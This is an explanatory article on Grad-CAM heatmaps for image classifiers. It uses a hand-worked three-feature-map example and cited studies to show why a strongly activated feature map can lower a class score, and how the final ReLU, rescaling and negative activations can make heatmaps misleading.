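# Grad-CAM's gradient weights: why a strongly activated feature map need not raise the class score

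## How Grad-CAM turns activations and gradients into a heatmap

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) is a method for explaining the output of an image-classifying neural network. Given a photograph and a class, such as "tiger cat", it produces a heatmap, a coarse grid of brightness values that the user lays over the photograph. Bright areas should mark the parts of the image that matter for that class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) presented it in *Grad-CAM* as a method that works on a wide range of image networks without changing or retraining them. It also takes little computation, since it needs only one run of the network forwards and part of a run backwards.

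Grad-CAM is still widely used, including in medicine. In *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues (2026) reviewed 61 dental imaging studies, 36 of which used Grad-CAM. They caution that a heatmap can look anatomically sensible even if the bright region had no material influence on the output. In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 175 papers that apply Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers, a newer type of network without the feature maps that Grad-CAM needs.

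### From pixels to a class score

A convolutional network processes an image in layers. Each convolutional layer contains filters, which are small blocks of numbers learned in training. The network slides each filter over the layer's input and, at every position, multiplies the filter's numbers by the values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the input resembles the filter's pattern and small or negative elsewhere. Most networks then apply a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero.

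The numbers from one filter, arranged by position, form a grid called a feature map, or channel. Each number in the grid is an activation. Filters in early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, while those in late layers respond to larger patterns such as ears or wheels. VGG-16, one of the networks in the original Grad-CAM experiments, has 512 feature maps in its last convolutional layer, each with 14 by 14 activations.

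Nothing in a feature map refers to a class. A high activation in a map for striped fur means only that the filter responded strongly at that position. Whether striped fur counts for or against "tiger cat", and by how much, depends on the layers that follow. Those layers form the head of the network, which turns the last feature maps into one number per class. That number is the class score, or logit, and it can be any positive or negative number. A final function, softmax, converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

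$$P_c = \frac{\exp(y^c)}{\sum_{m} \exp(y^{m})}$$

Here $y^c$ is the score of class $c$, and the sum in the denominator runs over all classes. With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, softmax gives probabilities of about 88% and 12%. Grad-CAM uses the score before softmax. The probability of "tiger cat" changes whenever any other class's score changes, whereas its raw score is a separate output.

Grad-CAM also uses the partial derivative of the class score with respect to an activation, or the local derivative for short. This is the change in the score divided by a small change in the activation, in the limit as that change shrinks to zero, with every other activation in the layer held fixed. Its sign shows whether a small increase in the activation would raise or lower the score. For example, if the local derivative is −0.3, raising the activation by 0.01 lowers the score by about 0.003.

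### The procedure

The user first picks a class and a layer. Any class the network scores will do, so Grad-CAM can produce a map for "tiger cat" on a photograph that the network labels "boxer". The layer is usually the last convolutional one. Selvaraju and colleagues expected it to offer the best compromise, because its filters respond to meaningful parts of objects while its feature maps retain positional information, which later fully connected layers discard.

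The network then processes the image, and the program saves the activations of the chosen layer. Next, the program runs backpropagation, which computes derivatives layer by layer, starting from the output. Engineers use backpropagation in training to adjust a network's weights, but Grad-CAM leaves the weights unchanged. The program sets the starting signal to 1 for the chosen class and 0 for every other class, then works back to the chosen layer. This gives one local derivative for each activation in that layer, or 512 × 14 × 14 = 100,352 derivatives in VGG-16.

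Grad-CAM reduces these to 512 numbers by averaging the local derivatives over each map:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\,\partial y^c/\partial A_{ij}^k}{Z}$$

In this formula, $A_{ij}^k$ is the activation in row $i$ and column $j$ of feature map $k$, and $\partial y^c/\partial A_{ij}^k$ is the derivative of the score for class $c$ with respect to that activation. The sum runs over all positions in the map, and $Z$ is the number of positions, which is 196 for a 14 by 14 map. The result, $\alpha_k^c$, is the gradient weight of map $k$ for class $c$, and it can be positive, negative or zero.

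Selvaraju and colleagues describe the gradient weight as a "partial linearization" of the part of the network after the chosen layer. Grad-CAM treats that part as a weighted sum, with one weight per feature map, applied equally at every position. How good this approximation is depends on the network's head.

The program now multiplies every map by its gradient weight, adds the results position by position, and applies ReLU:

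$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

$A^k$ is the whole of map $k$, so $L^c$ is a grid of the same size, 14 by 14 in the example. Grad-CAM applies ReLU after adding the weighted maps, so a map with a negative gradient weight still lowers the total wherever its activations are high. ReLU then sets only the negative totals to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included this step because they wanted to see only what raises the score.

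To display the result, the program rescales the grid so that its values run from 0 to 1, and enlarges it to the size of the image. Enlargement usually uses bilinear interpolation, which sets each pixel to a weighted average of the nearest grid values. This makes the heatmap look smooth but adds no detail. Rescaling gives the brightest spot the value 1 whether the underlying total was large or tiny, so two heatmaps with equally bright spots can belong to classes with very different scores.

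### CAM, the older method, and what the map adds up to

Grad-CAM generalizes an earlier technique called class activation mapping, or CAM. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, wanted a network that had learned only from image labels to indicate where the labelled object was. Their method requires a particular kind of head. Global average pooling replaces each of the last feature maps by its mean, and a single linear layer then computes each class score as a weighted sum of those means:

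$$y^c = b^c + \sum_k w_k^c F^k, \qquad F^k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k$$

$F^k$ is the mean of map $k$, $w_k^c$ is the weight that training has given to that mean for class $c$, and $b^c$ is the bias, a constant that belongs to the class and does not depend on the image. The CAM map is the same weighted sum taken before the averaging, at each position separately:

$$M_{ij}^c = \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

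Grad-CAM produces a different heatmap for each class from the same photograph because each class has its own weights. For a picture of a domed building, the heatmap for "dome" covered the round upper part, and the heatmap for "palace" covered the flat lower part.

Zhou and colleagues had to change the architecture of existing networks to use the earlier method, CAM. They replaced the fully connected layers with global average pooling and a linear layer, then trained the modified networks further on 1.3 million images. The share of images for which the top-scoring class was wrong rose from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet. For AlexNet, an older network, it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two convolutional layers reduced it to 44.9%. Grad-CAM doesn't require this change because it takes its weights from derivatives, which exist whenever the layers after the feature maps are differentiable.

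On a network that already has the CAM head, the two methods give the same picture apart from the final ReLU, which CAM lacks. The derivation takes three steps. Raise a single activation $A_{ij}^k$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The mean $F^k$ rises by $\varepsilon/Z$, since the activation is one of $Z$ numbers in the average. The class score then changes by $w_k^c\,\varepsilon/Z$. Dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the local derivative:

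$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

The right-hand side contains neither $i$ nor $j$, so every position in a map has the same local derivative. Averaging $Z$ identical numbers changes nothing, and the gradient weight is

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}$$

The gradient weight thus equals the final-layer weight up to the constant factor $1/Z$. Selvaraju and colleagues omit this factor in their main text and set the two weights equal, and a shorter version, *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Das and colleagues, 2016), calls them "precisely" the same. In the appendix to the longer paper, however, Selvaraju and colleagues derive the factor and note that it drops out in the normalization, so it does not affect the heatmap.

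It does matter for the arithmetic. Adding up the Grad-CAM map over all positions, before ReLU, gives

$$\sum_{i,j}\sum_k \alpha_k^c A_{ij}^k = \sum_k w_k^c F^k = y^c - b^c$$

Because the head is linear, the map divides the class score, minus its bias, exactly among the positions of the grid. The bias has no location, so no heatmap can display it. (Zhou and colleagues define $F^k$ as a sum instead of a mean and set the bias to zero, so in their notation the CAM map adds up to the whole score.) *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that divide a network's output among its inputs, classifies Grad-CAM in general as lacking this additive property. In networks without global average pooling, the local derivatives within one map can differ.

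Even with the CAM head, the equality is guaranteed only before ReLU. ReLU sets negative totals, which count against the class, to zero, so the remaining values add up to more than $y^c - b^c$ whenever any position was negative. A class with a strongly negative score can therefore still have a bright spot in its heatmap if any position had a positive total.

### Activation, response and contribution

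Readers of heatmaps easily confuse three quantities. The activation $A_{ij}^k$ measures how strongly a filter responds at a position. The local derivative measures how the class score would change if that activation changed slightly. Their product is the contribution, which in a linear head is exactly the amount the activation adds to or subtracts from the class score.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate the last two with an example about money. A linear model predicts the capital $C$ that an investor will have in ten years from two investments:

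$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar in the second investment adds almost ten times as much to the final capital as one in the first. Now suppose the investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The final capital is $115,000, with $105,000 from the first investment and $10,000 from the second. (The paper misprints the last figure as $1,000, which would not add up to the total.) The first investment contributes more despite its lower rate. The investor can use the rates to decide where to put the next dollar, but needs each rate multiplied by the amount invested to explain where the $115,000 came from.

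The amount invested corresponds to the activation, and here the larger amount also makes the larger contribution, which depends on both rates being positive. If the first rate were −1.05 instead of 1.05, as if the first sum were a debt, the $100,000 would still be by far the larger amount, but it would take $105,000 away from the total. The same often happens with feature maps. Activations are never negative after ReLU, so the local derivative alone determines the sign of each contribution. A map can therefore have the highest activations in its layer and lower the class score more than any other map, and a picture of the activations alone would not show this.

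The field's vocabulary makes it easy to assume that a strongly activated feature map must raise the class score. The name "class activation map" mentions only activations, but the map is a weighted sum, and the weights supply the information about the class. Zhou and colleagues say that the weight $w_k^c$ indicates the "importance" of a map for a class, and Selvaraju and colleagues use the same word for $\alpha_k^c$. Yet a map with a large negative weight is also important, in the sense that the score would be quite different without it. Derivatives are also harder to interpret when the head is not linear, because a rate that holds for a tiny change need not hold for a large one. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) reviewed 57 papers on methods of this kind in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*. They list as a weakness of gradient-based methods that gradients measure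 local sensitivity, which is not necessarily causal contribution.

A bright region in a heatmap could therefore mean that filters responded strongly there, that the class score is sensitive to what is there, or that what is there raised the score. A dentist who sees a bright patch over a tooth, beside the word "caries", will naturally assume the third. For a network with global average pooling and a linear head, a bright region shows where the contributions of all the feature maps add up to a positive total, and its brightness is relative to the brightest place in the same image. It is impossible to tell from the total at a position which maps raised it and which lowered it, and a position where strong contributions cancel looks the same as one where no filter responded.

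## A three-map network worked by hand

A network with three feature maps of four activations each is small enough to work through on paper. Suppose an image has passed through the convolutional layers and ReLU, leaving these feature maps in the last layer:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&8\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^3=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

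The top row of each grid corresponds to the top half of the image. The head is the kind that CAM requires, with global average pooling followed by one linear layer, which here has no bias. The weights for the three maps, in order, are 2, −1 and 1 for "cat", and −1, 2 and 0 for "dog". These numbers are invented, but the pattern of signs is ordinary. For instance, if the filter behind $A^2$ responded to floppy ears, training could well give its map a positive weight for "dog" and a negative one for "cat".

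### Scores and maps

The means of the three maps are 2, 2 and 0.5, so the class scores are

$$y^{\text{cat}} = 2\cdot 2 - 1\cdot 2 + 1\cdot 0.5 = 2.5$$

$$y^{\text{dog}} = -1\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 2 + 0\cdot 0.5 = 2$$

The network answers "cat", but only just. Softmax turns a lead of 0.5 into a probability of about 62%.

Weighting the whole maps instead of their means gives one grid per class:

$$M^{\text{cat}} = 2A^1 - A^2 + A^3 = \begin{pmatrix}8&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad M^{\text{dog}} = -A^1 + 2A^2 = \begin{pmatrix}-4&12\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

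The four numbers for "cat" average 2.5 and those for "dog" average 2, and these averages are the two class scores. Each map has four positions, so the factor $1/Z$ is a quarter, and a program would get 2 and 0.5 where the cat grid above has 8 and 2. The heatmap is the same either way, but each activation contributes a quarter of its weighted value to the score.

ReLU leaves the cat grid as it is and replaces the −4 in the dog grid with 0. Rescaling then divides each grid by its largest value:

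$$L^{\text{cat}} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.25&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad L^{\text{dog}} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The heatmap for "cat" is bright at the top left and faint at the bottom left. The heatmap for "dog" is bright only at the top right.

### The strongest activation lowers the cat score

The highest activation in the layer is the 8 in $A^2$, twice as high as any other. The weight of $A^2$ for "cat" is −1, so the map lowers the cat score by 2. In *Understanding Character Recognition using Visual Explanations Derived from the Human Visual System*, Ralekar, Choudhary and colleagues (2021) state the general rule that when a map's gradient weight is negative, its strongest activation receives the most negative value.

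A direct check is to delete a map by replacing all its activations with zero, and then recompute the scores. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, the documentation of a software library for explaining networks, calls this procedure ablation.

| Map deleted | Cat score | Dog score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 2 |
| $A^1$ | −1.5 | 4 |
| $A^2$ | 4.5 | −2 |
| $A^3$ | 2 | 2 |

Deleting $A^2$ raises the cat score to 4.5 and the probability of "cat" above 99%. $A^1$ and $A^2$ have the same mean activation, so deleting them has opposite effects only because their weights differ. $A^3$ has the weakest response of the three, a small activation at the bottom left, but deleting it removes the lead of "cat" and produces a tie.

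### Cancellation between maps

The cat heatmap has two zeros, one at the top right and one at the bottom right. They look identical, but the sums behind them are quite different:

| Position | $2A^1$ | $-A^2$ | $A^3$ | Total for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Top right | 8 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No filter responded at the bottom right, so the weighted sum there is zero. The top right has the most total activation in the layer, with activations of 4 and 8, but the sum is also zero there because $A^1$ adds 8 and $A^2$ subtracts 8. Reversing the signs of the gradients to compute a negated map would still give zero at both positions. All the cancellation here is between maps, because each map in this head has the same local derivative at every position and nothing can cancel within a map.

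The zero at the top right is correct. Setting every activation at that position to zero would leave the cat score at 2.5, so the position has no net effect on it. (The dog score would fall from 2 to −1.) The network still detected something relevant to "cat" there, since halving the 8 in $A^2$ would raise the cat score to 3.5. Halving the activations at the bottom right, by contrast, would change nothing, because they are already zero.

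Chamas, Khalfaoui-Hassani and Masquelier (2024), in *Dilated Convolution with Learnable Spacings makes visual models more aligned with humans*, try to prevent this kind of loss. Their variant, Threshold-Grad-CAM, applies ReLU to each weighted map before adding the maps together. It then divides by the maximum and sets everything below 0.3 to zero. In the example, ReLU wipes out the negative values from $A^2$, and the sum becomes

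$$\begin{pmatrix}8&8\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The top right is now as bright as the top left. However, these numbers average 4.5, which is the cat score with $A^2$ deleted. The variant recovers the support from $A^1$ at the top right by leaving out the negative contribution from $A^2$, so its heatmap fits a network without $A^2$. The threshold then removes the bottom left, where the rescaled value is 0.25, even though "cat" leads because of that position.

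Keeping separate grids for the positive and negative weighted activations is safer. The top right cell would then be 8 in the positive grid and −8 in the negative grid, while the bottom right cell would be zero in both.

Even a true zero in a feature map describes only the chosen layer. *Inferring the Class Conditional Response Map for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2021) points out that a strong activation in an earlier layer can, through negative weights, suppress the response of a later filter. ReLU then turns the negative sum into zero. The bottom right of the example could therefore be a patch of blank wall, or a patch whose patterns suppressed the responses of all three filters.

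### What rescaling removes

Dividing every activation in the example by 100 lowers the cat score from 2.5 to 0.025 and the largest value in the cat grid from 8 to 0.08. The heatmap stays the same because the program then divides the grid by 0.08 instead of 8.

Common software sets negative totals to zero and divides by the maximum by default. *Grad-CAM class activation visualization* (fchollet, 2020) gives code that does this for the Keras library. Its heatmap for "African elephant", which scores 9.86, reaches 1 at its hottest cell, and so do its two heatmaps for a second photograph, one for "chow", a breed of dog, at 4.61 and one for "Egyptian cat" at 4.38.

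Now add a class "rabbit" to the example, with weights −1, −1 and 1. Its score is −3.5, a firm rejection, and its grid before ReLU is

$$M^{\text{rabbit}} = \begin{pmatrix}-4&-12\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

ReLU removes everything except the 2, and rescaling turns the 2 into 1. The rabbit heatmap now has a spot as bright as the brightest spot for "cat". If the third weight were 0 instead of 1, no positive value would remain and the heatmap would be blank. Ralekar and colleagues got such blank heatmaps for some of their character images.

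The formula for rescaling also matters. Wall and colleagues give the version that subtracts the smallest value before dividing by the range, known as min-max rescaling. After ReLU it usually gives the same result as dividing by the maximum, since the smallest value is usually zero. Without ReLU it can be misleading. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, lists min-max rescaling as an option for CAM, which has no ReLU. Applied to the dog grid, it gives

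$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}$$

The empty bottom half of the image is now at a quarter of full brightness only because something at the top left counted against "dog". According to the textbook, an outlier also squeezes all the other values into a narrow range of brightness.

One remedy is to use the same scale for a whole set of heatmaps. In *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024) do this for classifiers that detect damaged barley grains, dividing by the 99th percentile over the set to limit the influence of outliers. *Integrated feature analysis for deep learning interpretation and class activation maps* (2024) applies a common scale to Grad-CAM on handwritten digits and on photographs of cats and dogs. The heatmaps then fade as the network's confidence falls, unlike those rescaled in the ordinary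 way.

*Visual-TCAV* (2024) includes a control test for a related type of heatmap, which shows where a concept appears in an image. The test used 200 images with an artificial tag and 200 images of the same classes without it. Rescaling each image separately substantially raised the values on the untagged images, making the concept appear present where it was absent.

A shared scale restores the sizes of the local totals, but the class with the higher peak can still have the lower score. Dividing both grids in the example by 12 gives "cat" a peak of about 0.67 and "dog" a peak of 1, although "cat" has the higher score. The dog score is lower because of the −4 at the top left, which ReLU has removed from the heatmap. Anyone comparing heatmaps between classes therefore needs the class scores as well.

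### When activations can be negative

$A^2$ counts against "cat" because its weight is negative and its activations are not. A negative weight means evidence against the class only if the activations are zero or more. (Even then, "against" refers to the raw score, because adding the same amount to every class's weight for a map can reverse the sign without changing any probability.)

If the 8 in $A^2$ is changed to −8 and nothing else changes, the mean of the map becomes −2. The weight of −1 turns this into a contribution of +2, and the cat score becomes 6.5. The gradient weight of $A^2$ is as negative as before, but deleting the map would now lower the cat score from 6.5 to 4.5. The derivative is still correct, because raising the activation from −8 towards zero would reduce the score, but its sign no longer shows whether the map's current values raise or lower the score.

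ReLU rules this case out, and Selvaraju and colleagues computed Grad-CAM on maps after ReLU. Many newer networks instead use smoother functions, such as GELU and SiLU. GELU gives a negative output for every negative input (*Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, 2026), and SiLU has a minimum of about −0.28 (*ANNZ+*, 2024). Those negative values are small, but other designs allow larger ones.

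Chamas and colleagues had trouble with two networks, ConvFormer and CAFormer, whose StarReLU function has a learned scale and a learned bias. They compared heatmaps with the ClickMe dataset, for which players of an online game marked the parts of each picture most useful for recognizing the object. They measured agreement by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two heatmaps rank all positions in the same order and around 0 when the rankings are unrelated. On ConvFormer, the correlation was −0.04 with Grad-CAM and 0.71 with Threshold-Grad-CAM. On CAFormer, it was 0.17 with Grad-CAM and 0.56 with Threshold-Grad-CAM.

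They suspect StarReLU, and negative activations probably do contribute. But the variant also raised the score of ResNet-50, an older network whose blocks end in ReLU, from 0.61 to 0.71, so some of the gain must have another source. It could come from preventing cancellation between maps, or from the threshold of 0.3, which they chose because it gave the best results on ClickMe. Agreement with people's markings also tests localization more than faithfulness.

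Vision transformers routinely produce negative activations. These networks cut the image into patches and represent each patch by a list of numbers. To apply Grad-CAM, users commonly take the numbers from a normalization layer in the last block and arrange them as if they were feature maps. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) does this too. Normalization subtracts the average of each patch's numbers, so some become negative unless all the numbers are equal. A learned scale and bias then adjust the results, but nothing forces them to be positive.

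The example shows what this can do to a heatmap. Subtract 4 from every activation in $A^2$, and give the linear layer biases of −4 for "cat" and 8 for "dog" to compensate. The new network produces the same two scores as the old one for every image. Its cat grid, however, is

$$\begin{pmatrix}12&4\\6&4\end{pmatrix}$$

The bottom right, where no filter responded in the original network, now has a total of 4 in favour of "cat", because the absence of the dog-like pattern is represented by −4 in $A^2$ and the negative weight makes that contribution positive. Dividing by the maximum gives this corner a brightness of 0.33. Min-max rescaling happens to remove the shift and restore the original heatmap, so two programs that rescale differently could draw different heatmaps for the same network and image.

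Some of the vision transformer heatmaps that Wall and colleagues computed look almost inverted, with bright surroundings and a dark object. Negative weights on negative background activations would produce this pattern, although their comparison did not isolate the cause. Users can check whether this could happen by printing the lowest activation in the chosen layer. If it is below zero, they need the signs of both the activations and the gradient weight to tell whether a map raised or lowered the score.

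## The cat and dog photograph in the original paper

Selvaraju and colleagues explain much of their method with one photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. VGG-16 gives "boxer" a probability of about 0.4 and "tiger cat" about 0.2, and the Grad-CAM map for each class covers the right animal. The photograph suits a discussion of negative evidence unusually well because, unlike most photographs, it contains an obvious rival class, and whatever counts against "tiger cat" could plausibly be the dog.

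### The reason for the final ReLU

Selvaraju and colleagues describe the features they want ReLU to keep as pixels whose intensity should increase to raise the class score. They add that negative pixels probably belong to other categories in the image.

"Pixels" here must mean positions in the grid of feature maps. In a linear head, raising every activation at a position by 1% changes the score by 1% of that position's total contribution. If that total is positive, strengthening all the activations there in proportion would raise the score. Brightening that part of the photograph might not, because it doesn't necessarily strengthen the activations in proportion.

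The remark about other categories is a guess about photographs and does not follow from the formula. A position has a negative total whenever the maps with negative gradient weights outweigh the positively weighted ones there. The filters that produce the negatively weighted maps may be responding to a dog, but they could equally be responding to grass behind the cat or to a part of the cat that looks more like another species.

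A later experiment by Selvaraju and colleagues suggests what such filters detect. They used an existing technique to name the filters of a VGG-16 network trained to recognize scenes. For the class "book-store", filters with strongly positive gradient weights detected books and shelves, while those with strongly negative weights detected sky, road, water and cars. The negative filters would subtract little in a photograph of a shop's interior, where they have little to respond to. In a photograph of a shop front, however, a strip of sky in the background could produce a negative patch.

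Photographs of birds test this more directly. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, computed Grad-CAM without the ReLU for a VGG-16 network trained on CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species. They picked images at random from those where the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1. In every image they show, the negative area was much larger than the positive area. These photographs typically contain a single bird, so the negative areas must consist largely of background or of the bird itself.

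Eriksson and colleagues' result is based on a handful of images from one network, and the paper they were trying to reproduce reported the opposite, with much larger positive areas. They suspect that the two teams drew the maps differently. Still, their result is hard to reconcile with a general rule that negative values mark other categories.

Some later descriptions of the ReLU are less accurate. *Demystifying Deep Learning-based Brain Tumor Segmentation with 3D UNets and Explainable AI* (2025) interprets negative gradients as a sign that a feature is unimportant to the model. That interpretation would be reasonable for a gradient near zero, but not for a large negative one.

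The argument for applying the ReLU after the sum is stronger than the argument for removing negative values. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) calls the ReLU a heuristic but defends this placement. It treats each value in the heatmap as a Shapley value, which is a position's average effect on the output when it joins different selections of the other positions. Applying the ReLU after the sum hides positions whose net effect is negative, while applying it earlier would change the net effects themselves.

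### Better boxes from a map that ignores sign

Selvaraju and colleagues tested the ReLU on the ImageNet localization challenge, which requires classifying the object in a photograph and drawing a box around it. They kept the regions where the heatmap exceeded 15% of its maximum and drew the box around the largest connected one. A prediction is correct if the class is right and the overlap between the predicted and labelled boxes is at least half the total area they cover. The top-1 error is the percentage of images for which the prediction for the network's highest-scoring class is wrong.

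| Version of Grad-CAM | Top-1 localization error |
|---|---|
| Standard | 59.65% |
| Without the final ReLU | 74.98% |
| With absolute gradients | 58.19% |

The large rise without ReLU is puzzling, because a negative value lies below 15% of the maximum whether or not ReLU has set it to zero, so the boxes should be almost the same. Enlarging the map before or after ReLU can shift their edges slightly. CAM has no ReLU, yet Zhou and colleagues reached an error of 57.20% on a modified VGGnet with a threshold of 20%. *Weakly Supervised Object Detection with 2D and 3D Regression Neural Networks* (2019) similarly notes that setting negative values to zero changes the picture but not its detections, because the detections come from the highest values.

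Rescaling may be the cause. If the program rescaled the map to run from 0 to 1 before applying the threshold, negative values would have raised every zero above 0. In the three-map network, min-max rescaling of the dog grid put the empty half at 0.25, which is above a threshold of 0.15. Selvaraju and colleagues don't describe this step, so the cause remains uncertain.

The Grad-CAM paper attributes the additional errors to negative values, which it says indicate confusion between several classes in the image. But the same appendix notes that most ImageNet images contain only one class, so other classes are unlikely to explain all of these errors, which affect about 15 images in 100.

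The version with absolute gradients replaces each local derivative with its absolute value before averaging. A filter that lowers the class score then brightens the map as much as one that raises it. The change reduced the error by about 1.5 percentage points. Selvaraju and colleagues thought the maps looked slightly worse, and pointed out that images with one class are a poor test of whether a map can tell classes apart.

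The three-map network shows how a map can gain accuracy in this way. Its cat weights of 2, −1 and 1 become 2, 1 and 1, and the weighted sum is

$$2A^1 + A^2 + A^3 = \begin{pmatrix}8&16\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose the photograph contains a single cat that fills the top half. With a threshold of 15%, the two top cells remain in the absolute map, and the box around them is exactly right. In the standard map, the two left cells remain, and the overlap between their box and the labelled one is only a third of the combined area, which counts as an error. Yet the absolute map is brightest at the top right, where the contributions to the cat score add up to zero. The absolute map for "dog" is also brightest there and gives the same box.

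A part of an object that lowers the score for the object's class is still part of the object. Including it in the map improves the outline, which is what the localization score measures. This is also why *Beyond Softmax* (2025) could generally improve its boxes by setting negative weights to zero. A lower localization error is therefore weak evidence that a map correctly shows whether each feature raises or lowers the class score.

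When Selvaraju and colleagues let only positive gradients pass backwards through the network's ReLU layers, the error rose to 83.95%. They concluded that negative gradients also carry important information for distinguishing classes.

### The negated map

Selvaraju and colleagues also propose a map of evidence against a class, which they call a counterfactual explanation. It reverses the sign of every local derivative and leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged:

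$$L_{\text{neg}}^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_k (-\alpha_k^c) A^k\right) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(-\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

The bright regions of a negated map should be those that would make the network change its decision, so removing the concepts found there should make it more confident in the class. The paper illustrates this with two negated maps of the cat and dog photograph, one for each animal. One would expect the evidence against each animal to lie on the other. The paper does not measure how the scores change when the highlighted regions are removed.

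*Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (2022) calls the method Counterfactual-CAM and describes it as decreasing the effect of the predicted class. The method takes the same weighted sum but keeps the negative part instead of the positive part. It does not alter the image or run the network again, although the name might lead readers to expect that. The ordinary map and the negated map together contain no more information than one map without ReLU.

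For the three-map network, the weighted sum for "cat" is 8 at the top left, 2 at the bottom left and zero elsewhere. Reversing the signs gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}-8&0\\-2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

and ReLU leaves nothing. The negated cat map is blank, although $A^2$ takes 2 points from the cat score, because the cancellation at the top right comes before ReLU and changing the signs doesn't undo it.

The blank map is right if "removing" means erasing whole regions, since no region lowers the cat score on balance. But Selvaraju and colleagues write about removing concepts, and the negated map doesn't show that deleting the dog-like pattern in $A^2$ would raise the cat score.

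The negated map works better for "dog". Negation turns the −4 at the top left of the dog grid into 4, the only value left after ReLU. Erasing that position would raise the dog score from 2 to 3. But rescaling gives this spot full brightness, the same as the 12 in the ordinary dog map, so the evidence for and against "dog" looks more evenly balanced than it is.

*Explainable Image Recognition via Enhanced Slot-attention Based Classifier* (2024) also warns that negating the gradient may not highlight the regions that count against a class, and attributes this to the linear classifier. Its method instead computes a heatmap of negative evidence during the network's forward pass.

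### Networks with a single output

Sign is easier to interpret when a network answers a yes-or-no question with one number, $z$. A sigmoid function converts it into the probability of "yes":

$$P_{\text{yes}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

"No" gets the remaining probability. Anything that lowers $z$ makes "yes" less likely and "no" more likely by the same amount, so evidence against one answer is evidence for the other. Setpal and Liu (2026) make this point about HiResCAM in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*. HiResCAM is a relative of Grad-CAM that multiplies each activation by its own local derivative. Its maps already compare the two classes when the network has one output, but they don't compare classes when it has several.

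The three-map network can be rebuilt with a single output for "cat rather than dog", by subtracting its dog weights from its cat weights. The new weights are 3, −3 and 1, and $z$ is 0.5, which gives the same 62% probability of "cat" as before. The weighted sum is now

$$3A^1 - 3A^2 + A^3 = \begin{pmatrix}12&-12\\2&0\end{pmatrix}$$

This time the negated map is bright at the top right and shows the evidence for "dog". The original network makes the same predictions, but its negated cat map was blank because its cat score depends only on the evidence for "cat".

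Ordinary Grad-CAM on such a network always maps evidence for "yes", even when the answer is "no". Zhang, Bieri and Günther (2024), in *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes*, solve this by differentiating $|z|$ instead of the output $z$. When $z$ is negative, every derivative changes sign, and the map shows support for "no". *Attention IoU* (2025) does the same for its maps of facial attributes. Differentiating $|z|$ differs from taking the absolute value of each gradient because it reverses either all the signs or none of them, so filters with opposite effects still have gradients of opposite sign.

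Zhang and colleagues applied the method to 10,458 frontal portraits from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with 40 attributes. For many unevenly distributed attributes, the map for the more common answer was bright in the corners of the image or blank. They measured how much of each heatmap lay in the part of the face where they expected the evidence to be. For "heavy makeup", which applies to 38% of the faces, an average of 62% of the heatmap lay there when the network answered "yes" and 24% when it answered "no". In a second network, trained with extra weight on the rarer answers, the figures were 68% and 59%, and the bright corners disappeared.

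They attribute the blank maps to the bias, which is convincing because no heatmap can display the bias. They also conclude that no feature of the image influenced those answers, but this doesn't follow. If the bias is −3 and the image contributes +1, then $z$ is −2 and the network answers "no". The features favoured "yes", so ReLU removes them from the map for "no". A blank map shows that no position had a net contribution towards the answer, but some may have contributed against it.

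### Comparison with occlusion

To test faithfulness, Selvaraju and colleagues compared their heatmaps with occlusion maps. To make an occlusion map, they covered one patch of the photograph at a time, ran the network again and recorded the change in the class score. This takes many runs, but it measures the actual effect of hiding each patch. On 2,510 images from the PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset, the average rank correlation between the two kinds of map was 0.254.

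A correlation of 0.254 is low. Squaring it suggests that the ranking of positions in one map accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The average over so many images supports a general tendency for brighter regions to have larger effects, but it gives little assurance about a particular bright region in one photograph.

Selvaraju and colleagues emphasize that other methods scored lower, with guided backpropagation at 0.168, CAM at 0.208 and c-MWP at 0.220. Some of the difference from CAM may come from the networks rather than the methods, since CAM needs a network with a different head.

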